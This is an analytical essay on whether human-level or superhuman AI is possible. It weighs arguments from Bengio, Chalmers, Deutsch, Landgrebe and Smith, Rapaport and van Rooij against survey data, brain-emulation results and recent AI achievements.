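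Seth and Cao each make a point that could still affect what machines can do. Seth raises the possibility that consciousness is necessary for some forms of intelligence, in which case a computer that could not be conscious would lack them. But he also says that the laws of nature plausibly allow either intelligence or consciousness to exist without the other. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Simulating the whole brain at that level might need more time and space than exist. This is a good objection to Chalmers's idea of emulating a brain by simulating its smallest physical processes. It has much less force against a coarser simulation, or against an AI that does not copy the brain at all.

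Bengio was roughly right about what someone must believe to reject Hypothesis 1, but a person can reject computational functionalism without rejecting the hypothesis. For example, someone who thinks no computer will ever feel anything can still expect computers to outperform people at every intellectual task.

Bengio later set consciousness aside in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He wrote that it is unclear whether human-level AI requires consciousness, and that the risk depends on an AI's abilities and goals. An AI that could kill people and had that goal would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. He thought the question of whether AI has "true" intelligence was a distraction for the same reason. His standard was now an AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, except those that require physical action.

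This is close to Chalmers's decision to define intelligence by behaviour, and it is a sensible choice for an argument about risk. But it makes the argument depend less on the brain and more on whether a computer can get the same results by any method. Bengio's evidence on this point was the rise in AI performance over decades of research.

### What the surveys asked

Bengio wrote that scientists generally agree on Hypothesis 1, and that this agreement comes from a consensus among biologists that brains are complex machines. It is very plausible that biologists agree on that. But Hypothesis 1 goes beyond the claim that brains are machines, and the surveys that come closest to measuring agreement with it covered other questions.

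For the largest survey, reported in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 topics. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 52% for physicalism about the mind, roughly the view that the mind is entirely physical, and 32% against it, with most of the rest choosing some other answer. Philosophers who reject physicalism may still accept Hypothesis 1. Chalmers, for example, has sympathy for dualism but thinks that human-level AI is possible.

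Another question asked for the best theory of consciousness. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that 33% chose functionalism, 22% dualism and 13% the identity theory, which equates mental states with brain states. Pelczar calls functionalism the dominant view, though most respondents did not choose it. The question did not mention computation or intelligence. Asked about Searle's Chinese room, 67% said it does not understand Chinese and 18% said it does. Searle stipulates that the room gives perfect answers, so someone in the majority can still believe that a computer could answer as well as any human.

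Neuroscientists have answered a narrow question about brain emulation. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and his colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a paper published in 2025. The main result, quoted in BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain*, was that 70.5% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on how neurons are connected and how strong the connections are. The respondents did not agree on which specific features, or what level of detail, are critical.

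The survey also gave respondents published findings about the best-validated method of preserving a brain's structure. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying* reports that the typical respondent saw a 40% probability that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories and could eventually be uploaded to a computer. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reported this as a 40% probability that people might one day emulate a human brain, which is a different claim. A neuroscientist who thinks that preservation destroys memories would give the first claim a low probability, even if she had no doubt that the brain is a machine or that a living brain could be emulated.

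None of this contradicts Bengio, but it suggests that what he said about brains being machines is better supported than what he said about computational functionalism, on which philosophers are clearly divided.

### Why a brain is not enough

Even if Hypothesis 1 is true, no human brain is an example of superhuman intelligence. Chalmers argued that going beyond human level requires an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence.

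Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarked, it is not obviously a method that people can improve to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Emulation might still help indirectly, for example if researchers could modify emulated brains or learn from them how thinking works.

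A critic could reply that nothing can be more intelligent than humans, that no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones, or that people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers did not find these objections very plausible, but he did not claim to have refuted them.

Bengio gave the brain's limited power supply as one reason to doubt that it is the upper limit on intelligence. The brain had to evolve to run on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 graphics chips of the kind that companies used to train leading AI models in 2023 draws on the order of a million. Even if the brain were the best possible design for 12 watts, it would be surprising if nothing could do better with about 80,000 times as much power. The brain also uses energy very efficiently, needing about as much in twenty years as the cluster uses in two hours. Bengio acknowledged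 that brains had evolved useful learning tricks that AI systems lacked, and Hypothesis 2 applies only to a computer that already learns as well as a human.

One advantage of such a computer is that it could copy itself onto other machines, and the copies could pool what they learned. Each copy might read different books, work out how its parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned) should change, and send those changes to the rest, so that every copy would benefit from all the reading. Engineers already train large networks across many machines in much this way, which is partly why AI systems can learn from a large share of the internet.

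Computers can share what they have learned much faster than people can. Bengio estimated that humans communicate through language at a few bits per second. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even at 10 bits per second, transmitting it would take 1.6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 50,000 years. At 100 gigabits per second, it would take 160 seconds.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because a teacher does not need to transmit every connection in her brain. She can state a conclusion in one sentence, and the student can use what he already knows to understand it. Even a faster channel would not let her copy her skills directly, since no two brains have the same wiring. Seth discusses this contrast using the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term "mortal" computation, which means computation that cannot be separated from the hardware that performs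 it. Seth argues that if brains compute this way, they may be hard to reproduce in silicon. Mortal computation would also mean that what a brain has learned is lost when it dies, whereas a digital network can be moved to a new machine.

Whether these advantages amount to greater intelligence depends on the definition. Chalmers assumed that extra speed alone does not make a system more intelligent. Bengio's definition of superhuman AI requires only that a system outperform humans on a vast array of tasks. Speed, memory and numbers can all contribute to that, so his claim is easier to establish than Chalmers's.

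### Doubts about superhuman intelligence

Some sceptics accept that machines can think but consider the idea of superhuman intelligence confused. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, not a single scale with mice at the bottom, humans higher up and AI above them. Squirrels, for example, beat humans at remembering where they buried thousands of nuts. Kelly also expected trade-offs between abilities, so that no mind could be the best at everything. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), adding that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which a faster processor does not do by itself.

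They are right that "smarter than humans" is vague, and Pinker's point does limit how quickly an AI could learn about, say, the effects of a drug over ten years. But the argument for superhuman AI doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers restated it in terms of specific abilities, supposing that people can build systems better than themselves at some ability G, which might be programming, and that improvements in G bring proportionate improvements in the ability to build systems with more G. Each system could then build one with more G, and any other ability H that improves along with G, such as a certain kind of reasoning, would rise too.

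This version has its own weak point in the word "proportionate". Chalmers noted that a 10% improvement might lead to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Ability would then level off about 21% above where it began. That would rule out an intelligence explosion, but the system would still be better than its makers at G. To be superhuman in Bengio's sense, an AI only needs to beat people at enough different things.

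Kelly also doubted that anything other than brain-like tissue would think in a very human way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think this hardly matters, because they care about whether machines can predict and steer the world. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, they point out that the chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997. Deep Blue shows that a different method can work for chess, but one would need further examples to be confident about less tidy problems. Brains are not such examples, because they only show that their own way of thinking works.

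David Deutsch raises a different objection. He has no doubt that a computer could simulate a brain, since this follows from the principle he proposed in 1985. But he argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, minds are like universal computers, and no AI could have an idea permanently beyond human reach. It could only think faster and remember more, and people could use technology to do the same.

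The universality of computers is a theorem, but human universality is a conjecture that nobody knows how to test. Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory could matter a great deal. An AI that thought exactly like a good engineer, but a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Deutsch could accept this and still insist that the engineer could understand the result, given enough time to study it.

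## Impossibility claims since 2022 and the evidence against them

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain is a physical system but deny that any machine will ever match human intelligence. They first argued this in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The University at Buffalo, where Smith works, said in its announcement of the book that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. Both men are strict materialists, so they cannot be rejecting Bengio's first hypothesis on supernatural grounds, which was one of the two ways he saw to reject it.

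### A model nobody can obtain

The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's, reviewed the book. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out its argument in steps, which come to this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
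4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible, and superhuman AI is too.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use "complex" as a technical term in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system, in their sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They argue that computers only run models, so a faster computer doesn't help when there is no adequate model to run.

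Turing noticed in 1950 how hard it is to infer a machine's rules from its behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict new ones, and doubted that even a thousand years would be enough. This partly supports Landgrebe and Smith, because a brain is vastly more complicated than Turing's program. But Turing was answering people who thought that humans can't be machines because nobody can find the rules they follow, and his example also shows that someone can build a machine that no observer could model from the outside.

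### Three answers to the Church-Turing-Deutsch argument

If the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true and the brain is a finitely realizable physical system, a universal computer can simulate it. Deutsch meant a quantum computer, since an ordinary one cannot simulate quantum systems perfectly in his sense. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to this argument.

They correctly point out that the principle is a conjecture, so nobody can use it to prove that a computer could do what a brain does. But the lack of proof gives no reason to think that a computer couldn't.

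Their most important answer is about what a simulation needs. In quantum mechanics, the state ψ of an isolated system changes over time t according to

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of the system's parts. To use this equation for a brain, one would have to know H and the starting state ψ(0) of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state. They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if people knew these things.

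That large concession leaves the in-principle claim about digital computers intact and moves the dispute to what people can find out. Under quantum mechanics, no one can measure the complete state of a single brain, but an intelligent machine need not start in the same state as any actual brain. Thinking is also very unlikely to depend on the exact state of every particle, since people keep their memories and skills for decades while heat jostles the molecules in their brains and cells replace those molecules. Chalmers's emulation premise requires a machine to reproduce a brain's patterns of behaviour only approximately.

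Landgrebe and Smith's remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path of a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict an open environment. But real brains don't predict their environment well either. A simulated engineer who coped with surprises as well as the original would be a human-level AI, even if no one could predict what she would do next.

### The gamble

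A process is non-ergodic if the average of one history over time differs from the average over many parallel histories. In a bottle of water at rest, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the long run, so following one molecule for long enough gives the same average as measuring all of them at once. Landgrebe and Smith say this is no longer true when someone heats or shakes the bottle.

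They take a clearer example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so average wealth across many players rises by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time has a growth factor per round of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

and loses about 5% a round. Suppose everyone starts with $100. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average.

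Now suppose a simple program plays the same game but stakes only a quarter of its wealth each round. A win multiplies its wealth by 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.125, and a loss by 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. Its typical growth factor is

√(1.125 × 0.9) = √1.0125 ≈ 1.006

or about 0.6% growth a round, which turns $100 into about $186 after 100 rounds. The process is still non-ergodic, because average wealth grows twice as fast, at 1.25% a round. The program cannot predict a single toss, yet it does well. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not prevent competent action.

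Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. That is fair, since the odds in the gamble never change and whoever wrote the program knew them. But this means that non-ergodicity alone is not enough for their argument. They also need the claim that the human world keeps changing in ways that past data do not reveal.

This matters for machine learning because a low error on training examples guarantees a low error later only if the later examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour never meets this condition. They make a similar point about the theorem that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them, and it assumes the function stays fixed.

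Landgrebe and Smith are right about both guarantees, but a system can perform well without a guarantee, as people do. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they must think some physical mechanism produces it. Brains and machines face the same world, so its unpredictability cannot explain why an engineered mechanism could never do the same.

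### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport points out that "cannot" may mean that no known mathematics can model a complex system, or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger kind of impossibility and compare it to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will stop. But they offer no comparable proof. They say that a sufficiently large revolution in mathematics is impossible, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, though their descendants invented it.

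Rapaport also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the sort of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are nowhere near that reliable, and he thinks the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

Rapaport's best objection is to step 2. There is no generic human brain, so an exact emulation would have to copy a particular person's. But human abilities vary widely, and a human-level AI only has to fall somewhere within that range, by any method. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

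In the 2026 paper they argue that the whole system is needed because even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair the brain. This shows that a human brain depends on many of its parts working properly, but not that every intelligent system must have those parts. Similarly, the fact that birds can't fly without feathers is little evidence about what aircraft need.

Rapaport thought that the ChatGPT of 2023 only appeared to understand language, and that human-level AI would probably need to combine machine learning with older, symbolic methods. But he objected to calling human-level AI "impossible".

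### Is learning to be human too hard?

Landgrebe and Smith lack a formal proof, but a group of cognitive and computer scientists offered one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They assume that cognition is computation and that human-level AI is possible in principle, yet they argue that producing it by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that as the problem grows, the time required soon exceeds anything available.

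They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, present or future. She also has perfect data, consisting of as many pairs of a situation s and a human behaviour b as she wants, drawn from a distribution D. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that picks humanlike behaviours slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, B_s contains those a human might show in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are humanlike in a given situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A must beat that rate by a margin ε. The margin can shrink as n grows, but not too fast. Ingenia's method must also have a reasonable chance of finding such a program.

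The proof connects Ingenia's task to a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be intractable. The puzzle consists of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must say which. If Ingenia had a fast method that always worked, she could solve the puzzle quickly by applying her method to the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then checking whether the resulting program did better than a coin toss. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

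The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in this proof. According to his paper *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the proof introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but works only if D can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is far more orderly than that. For example, chess players make legal moves. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn the distribution of human behaviour.

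To show that the reasoning was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify years ago. By the same reasoning, learning to classify those photographs would be intractable, and so would even learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

One might try to repair the proof by appealing to procedures that people can carry out and whose results look random, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No learner could predict the results without the key, but as Guerzhoy says, that failure is not interesting. He did not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and he allowed that a better proof of intractability might be possible. As it stands, the theorem is no obstacle to human-level AI. Even a sound version would apply only to learning from examples of human behaviour, and an AI might become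 capable in another way, such as by practising on problems whose solutions it can check.

### What models of brains can do

Brain emulation is the method that Landgrebe and Smith's argument targets most directly, so progress there is a fair test of how far people can model a complex system. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field, with these approximate figures:

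| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | All | Half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small samples |

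Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but by 2025 they still had no model that did everything a worm does. One of the best models, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It moves in a realistic zigzag and follows chemical signals, but it does not yet reproduce the worm's other behaviours, which include several kinds of learning.

The fly results are more impressive. Philip Shiu, also an author of the report, and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the fly's wiring diagram. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold, so it is only a little more complicated than McCulloch and Pitts's. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections. Of the model's 164 predictions that were tested against experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming,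 91% were correct.

The model did this despite leaving out much of the fly's biology. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, it has no direct electrical connections between cells, and it mostly omits the chemicals that alter how neurons respond. This is good evidence that a crude model can capture useful parts of a complex system, but much weaker evidence about the whole fly, because the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits and the model has no body.

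A simulated zebrafish larva with virtual eyes and a jointed body can hold its position in a current, and so can a robot based on the simulation. Nobody has come close to emulating a mouse or human brain. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and were done only to test the computers.

The main obstacle to simulating a brain is a lack of data, not computing power. Ordinary computers can easily run a worm model, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), a large but not unimaginable amount. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one affects another, and some signals travel outside the wiring. Recordings of activity could help fill these gaps, but the methods that cover most of a brain are usually too slow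 to catch single impulses. Researchers also rarely have both the wiring and the recordings from the same animal. Even when they do, many settings of a model may fit the same recordings, so they need experiments that switch particular neurons on and off.

With recordings from 284 worms, one team's models could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting 180 steps ahead would take about 8,400 worms. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping the neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

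Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that obtaining the model is harder than running it. But the fly work counts against their claim that no useful model can be obtained. The remaining obstacles look like expensive measurements rather than mathematical barriers.

### A proof that was not in the training data

AI developers mostly do not try to copy brains, so their results test the conclusion more directly. Landgrebe and Smith attribute high test scores largely to contamination, where the questions or answers are already in a model's training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after an audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

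This is a good reason to distrust that test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test does not show that the ability is missing. But they also predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens they never met in training. (Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process.)

Six weeks after the date on that paper, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

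Contamination cannot explain this, because there was no existing proof for the training data to contain. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Even with his help, the result refutes the prediction that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data.

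Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system, because its rules never change and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. That would be a reasonable defence of their claim about open-ended environments, but it would concede to machines a large part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Software is closer to the untidy world they have in mind, and they say AI-written code has very high error rates, raises maintenance costs and too often causes outages. In a footnote they add that AI is very effective for programming if people review the output carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. This is hard to reconcile with very high error rates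 in the code the firm accepted, though a count of reversals would miss code that works but is expensive to maintain.

More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). These figures do not show why releases lagged. The cause could be weak code, the time people need to review and test it, or a shortage of ideas worth building.

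Neither the Lean proof nor the programming studies test whether an AI can repair an old house, comfort a grieving friend or lead an organisation for years while its purpose changes. They also provide little evidence of how well an AI chooses its own problems, since people set the goals in each case. Landgrebe and Smith emphasise practical skill, which people mostly use unconsciously, and argue that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Robots that learned such skills would be evidence against that claim.
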